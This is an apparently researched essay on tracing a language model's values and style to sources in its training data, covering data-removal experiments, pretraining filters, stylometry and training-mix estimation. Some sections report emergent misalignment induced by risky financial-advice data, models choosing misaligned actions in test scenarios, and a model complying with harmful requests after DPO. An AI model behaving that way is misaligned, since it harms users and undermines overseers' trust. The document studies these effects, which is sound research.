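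The prompt is also a problem because it contained the subreddit's name both in training and in use, and an earlier version repeated the name three times, according to The Decoder's *OpinionGPT demonstrates the impact of training data on AI bias*. Llama 2's original training data probably included a great deal about conservatives, so the word "AskConservatives" might have produced some of the same answers without any extra training. Giving the unmodified model the same prompt would show how much the subreddit's text added.

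Haller and colleagues warn that their "Americans" are only the Americans who post on that subreddit. This matters little for tracing values, because those posters are the community being traced.

### Two encyclopedias on the same subjects

Left-wing and right-wing forums discuss different topics, so a model trained on one learns its topics along with its opinions. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by training one copy of Qwen3 on 52,304 Wikipedia articles and another on the Grokipedia versions of the same articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok.

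Each copy then debated simulated users for five turns. Other models played the users and judged whether Qwen3 accepted their arguments. The design separated a user's politics from the position the user defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise as a burden on workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. The table shows how much more often Qwen3 accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users', in percentage points after statistical adjustment.

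| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that changing the source of the text while keeping the subjects the same is enough to remove a political lean. It doesn't show that Wikipedia created the lean. The original 8-billion-parameter model already favoured left-wing users, and so did the copy trained on more Wikipedia text. The lean could have come from newspapers or forums and survived the extra training. The test also measures whose arguments a model accepts, which may differ from the positions it takes when nobody argues with it.

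### Text that takes no political side

Added text can change the political views a model expresses even if almost none of the text is political. One experimenter had GPT-4o mini reword 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A language model labelled nearly all of the reworded excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on these excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The shift was smaller when half of the training text was in Wallace's own words.

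The excerpts are about evolution, so they can't have taught GPT-4.1 what to think about authority. The model probably already associated their style with a political character, as the persona selection view would predict. The excerpts were therefore enough only in combination with what the model had learned earlier, and the added text didn't come from the people who wrote the opinions it expressed. However, GPT-4o mini may have changed more than the style when it reworded the excerpts. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 on excerpts that GPT-4o mini had reworded in a plain style would test this.

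A test with human raters found no such transfer. People in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico rated neutral conversations, which gave about 600 pairs of better and worse replies per country. The researchers trained a copy of a small Qwen model on each country's pairs with DPO, then compared its survey answers with those of people in all four countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own country better than the others by 0.022 and 0.021. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs worse, by 0.033 and 0.016. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

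All four copies resembled American and British opinion most, with similarity scores of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. A few hundred ratings evidently did little to change what the half-billion-parameter model had learned in pretraining. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that small models acquire a political leaning from non-political examples written by larger ones, because the training data differed. A model with a known leaning wrote every reply in their experiment, whereas the ratings here came from people who disagreed among themselves and chose between replies they hadn't written.

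### Asserting and describing

Two communities with the same opinion may affect a model differently because they write differently. Brazilek and Dunn tested this in *Assert, don't describe*, their follow-up to the Wikipedia advocacy study. For each of ten features of writing, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 animal-welfare passages with the feature and another on 100 matched passages without it. They did this with five random seeds on each of two models, for a total of 200 training runs.

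They measured values with their 50 paired answers. A model's preference score is the average log-probability per token of the answer that puts animals first, minus that of the other answer. For six of the ten features, the table gives the score after training with the feature minus the score after training without it.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stated with certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
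| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A difference of 0.174 means the first answer's probability per token, relative to the second's, is about 19 per cent higher. Wikipedia's neutral style rules out most moral vocabulary, so an advocate's blog post might shift a model's values more than a Wikipedia edit of the same length.

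A positive number in the table may mean only that a feature limited the decline in score that fine-tuning on a few passages often causes. Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-animal answer in 48 of the 50 pairs, and Llama's score was 0.774. Passages with emotion words lowered it to 0.656, and the matched passages without them lowered it to 0.485. Passages with moral vocabulary raised it to 0.891.

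### Removing examples from the fine-tuning data

A developer who dislikes a trait could look for the training examples that cause it, delete them and train again. Rosser and Lee tried this on Olmo 3 in 2026 and found that, for most traits, it worked no better than deleting examples at random.

They started with the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after mid-training. To keep costs down, they trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning version. They selected seven behaviours that set the resulting model apart from the one they had started with:

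- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They then ranked all the training examples in four ways by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour. The first ranking used EK-FAC. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to recognise the behaviour in the model's activations. The third was based on comparing how SFT changed the activations on each training example with how it changed them on the test questions. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash read each example and scored it from −5 to 5.

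Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked 10 per cent of examples, then the top 25 per cent in a second round, retraining from the same starting point each time. For comparison, they also retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. At 10 per cent, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal. The overall result was similar at 25 per cent. Removal guided by one probe did seem to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the model's other behaviours had hardly changed from the starting point either.

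Removing 2,500 targeted examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2 per cent) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also deleted the markup for bold type from all the training data, and the model still used bold as often as before.

They then trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides appeared in both cases. Bold type and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. Coding problems were therefore enough to bring out a liberal lean in this model without any political examples in the SFT data.

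Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced refusal, and adding the top 25 per cent of examples to the coding problems restored it. This is what one would expect if a limited set of examples teaches refusal.

### A planted source

The rankings might have failed because the methods were poor. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mix produced emergent misalignment, but training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

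| Examples removed | Misaligned answers | Financial examples among those removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | 0 |
| Random half | 13.94% | 3,019 |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 |
| Top half by activations | 6.14% | 4,058 |
| Top half by probe | 2.65% | 4,583 |
| Top half by language-model judge | 0.00% | 5,837 |
| All the financial advice | 0.00% | 6,000 |

The judge and the probe worked very well. EK-FAC did hardly better than random removal, and with 800 answers per model, sampling error alone could account for its 1.8-point lead. EK-FAC also found more of the financial examples than the activation method did, yet removing them reduced misalignment much less. This suggests that a method that finds more text from the right source doesn't necessarily find the text that matters most, though each method was tested in only one training run.

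Success on this test doesn't imply success with the liberal lean, because a planted source is unusually easy to remove. The bad advice made up half of the data, looked different from the rest, and was the only text that taught the behaviour.

Now suppose that any 5,000 of the 25,000 SFT examples would be enough to make Olmo 3 answer like an assistant, and that the liberal lean comes with that role. Removing 6,250 examples leaves 18,750, nearly four times the number needed, so even a perfect ranking could not find 6,250 examples whose removal would make a difference. The developer would have to delete more than 20,000 before the lean weakened, and by then the model would no longer answer much like an assistant. Rosser and Lee saw something like this when they removed more and more of the examples that the judge had linked to presenting both sides. The behaviour declined at the same rate as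 when they removed random examples.

### Spread through the data or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first is that SFT does teach the behaviours, but through faint signals in nearly every example, including coding problems. The second is that the model had already learned them before SFT, as part of one or more assistant characters, and almost any assistant-like training brings them out.

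If SFT teaches the liberal lean, the model before SFT shouldn't have it, but if SFT only brings it out, the lean should appear whenever that earlier model can be made to answer properly. Rosser and Lee started the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay, " and, in a separate check, counted only its usable answers. This closed the gap with the fine-tuned model for most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean, but a clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

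This supports the second explanation for the liberal lean and agrees with Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3 leaned liberal before post-training. The explanation is also plausible because the mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that the developers reused in the SFT data.

The first explanation may still hold for some behaviours. SFT does seem to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering didn't remove this behaviour. Rosser and Lee also repeated parts of the experiment on the model from before mid-training. This model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

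If every SFT example contributes a little to the liberal lean, no group of SFT authors is responsible for much of it. If the model already had the lean before SFT, it came from mid-training or pretraining, which contain the text from forums, newspapers and encyclopedias, and no experiment on SFT data can identify its source.

Small effects would also have been hard to see, because the adapter trained on 1 per cent of the data gave a usable answer only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the published model. Training all the parameters on the full dataset might also teach behaviours that this short run only brought out.

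The judge's instructions also suited political traits poorly. Gemini had to ignore an example's topic and look for patterns such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement, so an essay that argues calmly for higher taxes could have scored zero for liberal lean. The same instructions worked on the financial advice, but such patterns can reveal that advice's flaws. EK-FAC and the probe also failed without using these instructions, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge.

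### Preference data, where removal worked

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri got a much better result in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied OLMo 2. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false claims about a competitor in no more than 50 words. After DPO, it often complied, but it still refused the same request without the word limit. The formatting instruction seemed to make the model less sensitive to the harm.

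To find the cause, they averaged the difference between the model's activations for a compliant reply and for a refusal over many such requests. They then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differed in the same direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, far more than removing random pairs did. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78 per cent but made the model slightly worse at maths.

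They also tried removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and leaving out the four most problematic cut harmful answers by 84 per cent. None of these removal experiments comes closer to dropping a community from post-training, though the sources here are models rather than people. The result also suggests that removing a source can work better than removing only its highest-scoring documents, which would make sense if the rest of its text has the same tendency. But if the twenty models contributed equally, four of them would account for about 75,000 pairs, so part of the advantage may come from removing more data.

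Xiao and Aranguri's success is compatible with Rosser and Lee's failures. Xiao and Aranguri removed a behaviour that the model hadn't shown before DPO. It concerned whether the model refuses, and refusal was also the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. The contrast in a DPO pair is explicit, whereas an SFT example on childcare may carry a political attitude only in passing. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* also reports that researchers can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, and that their predictions explain 90 per cent of the variation in what the model learns.

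Kowal and colleagues reduced an unwanted trait by filtering out 95 per cent of the examples, far more than the 25 per cent that Rosser and Lee removed. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from training on less text, regardless of which examples were removed.

### Retraining from scratch

Since Olmo 3's lean predates post-training, removal would have to begin with pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed writing about AI at that stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and used a list of terms to exclude pages about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeated text from the rest of the corpus so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

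The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the model trained without the writing about AI. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the filtered model clearly preferred the aligned action, while the unfiltered one preferred it only weakly.

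Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When Tice and colleagues kept all the original pages and added synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the data, misaligned choices fell to 9 per cent. Most of this benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of training. A small part of the corpus can therefore have a large effect if its text is consistent and appears late in training.

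The filter removed text about AI regardless of which community wrote it. Newspapers, science-fiction fans and AI safety researchers all write about AI, so the experiment can't show which group's text caused the effect.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. They trained each version twice. More 4chan text made the models write more toxic language, but it also made them better at recognising it. When Li and colleagues then steered the models' activations away from toxicity, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

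Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on the first set of questions. But after identical post-training, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. A community's text can therefore improve the finished assistant even if it makes the base model worse. To find out how a forum affected an assistant, an investigator has to put the models trained with and without the forum through the same post-training before comparing them.

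Removing text from pretraining can also work when the text is scattered. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and made them slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences caused the same loss of ability but reduced bias less, so the reduction in bias wasn't just due to having less text.

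In another version, a language model reworded the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, but bias fell surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the rewording introduced the language model's own biases. A simpler explanation may be that a stereotype teaches the same thing when stated politely.

### The experiment nobody has done

No published experiment appears to have trained a model from scratch without one named community's text and then measured its values. Researchers have done these two steps separately. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes models trained without one type of source at a time, but tested on answering questions. Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on different versions of their data for up to 150 billion tokens, and also tested the models on standard tasks.

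Cost is no longer the main obstacle for models of moderate size. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. That comes to about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour, the price Xiao and Aranguri assume. Two runs with a forum's text and two without it would cost about $200,000.

The harder problem is that most communities supply only a tiny share of the corpus. Removing 9.3 per cent of the data changed the share of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points. If effects were proportional to size, removing a subreddit that supplies 0.01 per cent of the tokens would shift a comparable measure by about 0.015 points. If two runs on identical data differed by about a point through chance alone, detecting the subreddit's effect would take thousands of runs.

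The effect of a community's text need not be proportional to its size, as the synthetic documents show. A forum that supplies most of the web's text on one subject would be a much better first candidate for removal, if the questions are about that subject and the researchers also remove copies of its posts that appear on other sites.

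## Writing style as evidence of the source

Outsiders can try comparing writing styles even on a commercial assistant whose developer discloses nothing, because they need only the model's answers and samples of text from the possible sources. Retraining a model without a forum's text, by contrast, requires access to the training data and a lot of money. Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to find out who wrote a text. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), it works well enough to threaten the anonymity of people who share even modest amounts of writing.

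Older stylometric methods measure features such as how often a writer uses function words like "of" and "but". Newer ones use language models. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They then measured every model's loss on books held out of training. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a book's author had the lowest loss on that book.

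Style is hard to separate from subject, however. When Stropkay and colleagues hid all the function words, the models still learned reliable patterns for six of the eight authors, compared with five when only the function words were visible. A classifier that matches an assistant's answers to a parents' forum might therefore be recognising words like "nursery" and "toddler", which are common in any text about childcare.

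An investigator may want to identify the model that wrote a text, the dataset a model learned from, or the community behind one of a model's values. Researchers can identify models very well and datasets fairly well, but neither ability lets them identify a community. For example, recognising that Claude wrote an answer in favour of free childcare doesn't show where Claude got that view.

### Naming the model

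In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that models of different sizes from the same family use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in similar proportions.

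Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, examined which features of a text identify the model that wrote it. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained classifiers on features ranging from punctuation to meaning. Using all the features, a classifier identified the right model for 81.4 per cent of the answers, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent when they removed the answers' beginnings and endings, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, and to 55.9 per cent when they also had a language model paraphrase the answers first. Visible habits such as headings and bullet points therefore account for only part of what makes a model identifiable.

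A classifier's accuracy also depends on how much freedom the prompt gives the model. On one set of prompts, a classifier identified the right model for 95 per cent of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 36 per cent of answers that rewrote a given text. Answers that express values are therefore among the easiest to assign to a model. But the classifier may be relying on phrases the model often uses rather than on the considerations it tends to emphasise.

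A clear difference in style doesn't rule out influence. Modarres and colleagues compared three pairs of models in which the smaller model was distilled from the larger, meaning it was trained to imitate it. A classifier could tell the models in each pair apart 75, 78 and more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The larger model certainly influenced the smaller one, yet the two were about as easy to distinguish as other models from the same family, or easier.

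### Fingerprints that come from no source

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether models that write differently must have learned from different text. They trained models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, varying one aspect of training at a time. The models continued the openings of web pages, and classifiers tried to tell which of three models had written each text. Random guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

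| What differed between the three models | Accuracy from word frequencies | Accuracy of a language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Step size in training | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Strength of the penalty on large parameters | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting parameters and order of the data | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting parameters only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Changing only the order of the training data made the models' word frequencies about as distinctive as changing both the order and the starting parameters. Data order had a similar effect in fine-tuning. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model on the same instructions in different orders, the classifiers were right about 40 per cent of the time.

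The order in which a language model sees its training documents affects its final parameters, so two copies trained on the same documents in different orders might differ slightly in style. One might write "however" slightly more often, and the other "but". Both copies trained on the same forums, newspapers and encyclopedias in the same amounts, so no source can explain the difference. If "however" is also common on a parents' forum, an investigator might wrongly credit the forum with the first copy's style.

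Collecting more text doesn't protect against this mistake. Suppose a classifier can identify which of two such copies produced a text only 55 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 texts from one copy will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The investigator can then be almost certain that the copies differ, even though the difference has nothing to do with their training data.

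These accidents of training probably explain only a small part of the differences between commercial models. Suzuki and colleagues found that the fingerprints faded when they trained models on up to a trillion tokens. They could also distinguish six public models, each trained on different data, with 85.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 16.7 per cent. They attribute this largely to the data. But some of the most useful features for telling the models apart were heading symbols and words such as "Category" and "Tags", which are often left over from web pages and reflect how developers cleaned the text more than who wrote it.

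A model can have a fingerprint even before it has been trained on any documents. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained network is already more likely to produce some tokens than others, depending on its random starting parameters. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such biases to identify a model at any later point in its training. Their method examines the numbers that the network computes rather than the text it writes, which may be why it still works after differences in the text have faded.

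### Naming the dataset

Documents can also carry traces of the dataset they came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to tell whether a document came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, three datasets that developers had filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. It was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. In telling C4 from FineWeb, the classifier reached 87.4 per cent, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63 per cent.

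Mansour and Heckel tested what the classifier relied on by having GPT-4o mini rewrite documents from C4 and FineWeb, then training new classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 87.4 per cent to 83.2 per cent after sentence-by-sentence rewriting and to 79.5 per cent after freer rewriting. When the instructions also discouraged line breaks, lists and other formatting, it fell to 66.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only the frequency of each word in the original documents reached 63.5 per cent. Formatting, vocabulary and content all contribute to the fingerprint, but none fully explains it.

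These fingerprints come mostly from the developers' choices. Programs for extracting text from web pages differ in where they insert line breaks, and filters differ in how much advertising they keep. Threads from the same parents' forum could be in all three datasets, so naming the dataset doesn't identify who wrote the text.

Models reproduce distinctive features of their training data. Mansour and Heckel took three existing models, each trained on a single web dataset (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and generated 8,192 texts from each by prompting it with a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15 per cent of these texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76 per cent of the original documents.

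The classifier had never seen text by any of the three models, so it can't have succeeded by learning quirks that each model picked up by accident in training. When Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on the models' own texts instead, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, probably because it could also use those quirks. To trace a source, it is therefore better to train the classifier on text from the possible sources than on the models' output.

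Mansour and Heckel also looked at a model trained on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. They used a classifier to sort the model's texts into seven categories, three of which were not in its training data. The classifier correctly assigned almost none of the texts to arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it wrongly assigned some to C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl. Style can therefore help establish whether a distinctive kind of text was in the training data, even when the data is secret.

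### LLMSurgeon

Mixture estimation infers what share of a model's training data came from each kind of source. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, pointed out that the shares in a model's output may differ from those in its training data. They derived a correction but left it out of their first experiment because it needs constants that were not available for real models. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, use a four-step method to correct for a different problem, classifier errors.

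1. Train a classifier on documents from each category, such as Wikipedia, books and code. Luo and colleagues use 5,000 documents per category. For each text, the classifier gives a probability for every category.
2. Run the classifier on other documents whose category is known, and record its average answers in a confusion matrix C. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the average probability that it gives to category j when the text really comes from category i.
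3. Have the model under study generate texts from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's answers over all of them. This gives an observed share pⱼ for each category.
4. Find the shares π₁, π₂ and so on that would best explain these observations, given the mistakes recorded in C.

The fourth step is called inversion because it works backwards from what the classifier reported to what the model probably wrote. It looks for shares that are not negative, add up to 1 and make this sum as small as possible:

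sum over all j of (π₁C₁ⱼ + π₂C₂ⱼ + … − pⱼ)²

Luo and colleagues tested the method on models whose developers had published the mix of their training data. They score an estimate by

accuracy = 1 − ½ × the sum over all categories of |true share − estimated share|

If the true shares are 0.3 and 0.7 and the estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, the accuracy is 0.9. The last column of the table shows the accuracy an investigator would get by guessing that everything came from the largest category, without studying the model.

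| Categories | Model | Accuracy | Guessing only the largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | LLaMA-7B | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| 6 broad sources | OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| 6 broad sources | Amber-13B | 78.9% | 68.5% |
| 17 parts of The Pile | Pythia-12B | 66.0% | 34.1% |
| 17 parts of The Pile | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 61.9% | 34.1% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30.4% | 13.0% |
| Broad sources, with C4 and Common Crawl separate | LLaMA-7B | 42.4% | about 67% |

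With six categories, much of the accuracy comes from most of the text being ordinary web pages. For OLMo 2, whose data is 95.5 per cent web text, the method scores 89.2 per cent, so guessing "all web" would have scored higher. The method does add information with 17 or 87 categories, but its estimates are much less accurate.

A method can also score well while making large errors on small sources, such as communities. For Olmo 3, the method's accuracy was 86.4 per cent, but it estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.31 per cent when the true share was 0.04 per cent. For LLaMA-7B, it estimated Stack Exchange's share at 0.06 per cent when the true share was 2.49 per cent. The Pile contains three sources that are close to being communities or groups of communities. The table gives their true shares and the estimates for three models trained on The Pile, all in per cent.

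| Source | True share | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B | GPT-Neo-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.95 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Hacker News, a technology forum | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The Hacker News estimate looks very accurate for Pythia-2.8B, but for GPT-Neo it is only about a quarter of the true share, so the Pythia result may be partly luck.

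The method worked better on text that differs sharply from the rest. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on mixes in which toxic text made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the tokens, and the estimates were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent. Overestimates of 2 to 3 points are small if an investigator wants to know whether a model trained on a lot of toxic text, but far too large for measuring a forum that supplies 0.01 per cent of the data.

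### Why similar communities are hard to separate

Suppose a model learned from only two communities, a parents' forum and a teachers' forum, whose true shares are 0.3 and 0.7. The model's texts have the same shares. A classifier with accuracy a, the same for both forums, will label this share of them as coming from the parents' forum:

labelled share = 0.3a + 0.7(1 − a)

If a is 0.8, the labelled share is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The investigator knows a from testing the classifier on the forums' own posts, and can recover the true share by inversion:

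estimated share = (labelled share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

This gives (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3, which is correct. Suppose the labelled share is off by 0.02, a typical error with about 600 texts.

| Classifier's accuracy | Labelled share | Estimate | Estimate if the labelled share is 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.380 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 52% | 0.492 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The error moves the estimate by 0.03 with the better classifier but by 0.5 with the worse one, enough that the investigator concludes most of the text came from the parents' forum when most of it came from the teachers'. The formula divides every error by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 for the better classifier and 0.04 for the worse one. This divisor approaches zero as the classifier's accuracy gets closer to chance.

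The same problem explains most of the fall in LLMSurgeon's accuracy. Code is easy to tell from Wikipedia, but C and C++ look alike, as do many other pairs among the 87 programming languages. C4 and Common Crawl are the extreme case, because C4 is a filtered version of the same web pages. Accuracy for LLaMA-7B was 95.1 per cent when Luo and colleagues treated the two as one category, and 42.4 per cent when they kept them separate.

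Generating more text reduces only random error. For the 52 per cent classifier to give as precise an estimate as the 80 per cent one, the random error in the labelled share must be 15 times smaller, which takes about 225 times as many texts. However many texts there are, the estimate will be wrong if the classifier's accuracy on the model's texts differs from its accuracy on the forums' posts. If it is right for 53 per cent of the model's texts instead of 52, the estimate will be 0.2 instead of 0.3.

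LLMSurgeon assumes that a model's version of a category has the same statistical features as the original text in that category. Mansour and Heckel could tell original documents from a model's imitations almost 90 per cent of the time, so this assumption is only approximately true. The mismatch may matter little for telling code from Wikipedia, but it could easily be larger than the difference between two parenting forums.

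In practice, a classifier also has to distinguish a forum from many other sources. Suppose a forum supplies 0.01 per cent of a model's training text, and a classifier recognises 90 per cent of its posts but wrongly attributes 0.1 per cent of all other text to it. If the model's output resembles the forum in the same proportion, then in a million generated texts the classifier will correctly flag 90 of the 100 that resemble the forum and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The investigator can subtract the expected 1,000, but if the true rate of false matches is 0.11 per cent, the estimate for the forum roughly doubles.

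The choice of prompts can cause even larger errors. LLMSurgeon's accuracy for OLMo-1B was 94.5 per cent with neutral prompts and 22.7 per cent with prompts that asked for explanations. For Amber-13B, the prompts asking for explanations did better, at 91.5 per cent against 78.9. Luo and colleagues chose neutral prompts because they were the most reliable across models, but researchers cannot check whether neutral prompts suit a model whose training data is secret.

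### Post-training

Mixture estimation works best on a base model, which produces text roughly like its training data. An assistant given a single token to continue is likely to respond with an offer to help. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training can shift a model's output away from the original training mix, which breaks their method's assumption.

Post-training doesn't completely erase the traces that pretraining data leaves in a model's writing. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell apart RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two datasets that are very easy to distinguish. It correctly classified 99.0 per cent of the original documents, 97.4 per cent of texts by base models and 89.1 per cent of texts by instruction-tuned versions. The error rate roughly quadrupled between the base models and the tuned ones. The differences between two similar forums would probably not survive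 tuning as well.

Post-training also leaves recognizable patterns in a model's writing. When Mansour and Heckel gave popular assistants prompts from OpenHermes, a public set of instructions, their classifier could distinguish every pair of models fairly well except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for which it did hardly better than guessing. A much stronger classifier still misidentified 30 per cent of that pair's responses. The two models were easier to tell apart on other prompts. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts.

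To test whether such training could cause the resemblance, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts. A classifier's accuracy in telling Qwen from GPT-4o then fell from 97.4 to 79.8 per cent. This confirms that training a model on another model's answers makes the two sound more alike, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's developers trained their model this way.

An assistant's style may therefore come from a different stage of training than its values. Olmo 3, for example, already leaned liberal before fine-tuning, but it used bold type less then. An investigator who traced its style might correctly identify GPT-4.1, one of the models that wrote its fine-tuning replies, and then wrongly conclude that the liberal lean came from GPT-4.1 too. Training on a style alone can shift the opinions a model expresses, but a match in style can't show whether the model's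 values came from the same source.

### Categories chosen in advance

A classifier can only assign text to the categories it was given. Suppose an investigator trains one on newspapers, Wikipedia and a gun owners' forum, but the language model under study learned much of its conversational style from a parents' forum. The classifier may label the model's output as gun forum text because both forums are full of short, informal replies. The investigator would then report that gun owners shaped the model's style, without any sign that something was wrong.

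Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover a category outside the list. Modarres and colleagues likewise assume that the model they are looking for is one of the candidates. Adding categories makes it less likely that the real source is missing, but it also adds pairs of similar sources that the classifier will confuse. This is a serious problem when the sources are communities, since Dolma alone includes posts from thousands of subreddits.

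Classifiers can also misattribute text when the sources overlap. Mansour and Heckel describe two datasets that draw on the same two kinds of text, A and B, in different proportions. A classifier learns to assign texts of kind A to the dataset that has more of them, even when they came from the other. Similarly, if school fees come up on two parenting forums but more often on one, a classifier might attribute everything a model writes about school fees to that one.

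### Evidence from tokenizers

One method avoids the problem of post-training by examining the model's tokenizer instead of its texts. A tokenizer is a program that divides a document into tokens before the model processes it. To build one, developers usually start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of these merges shows which pairs were most common in the sample. Many companies publish the ordered list of merges so that customers can estimate their costs.

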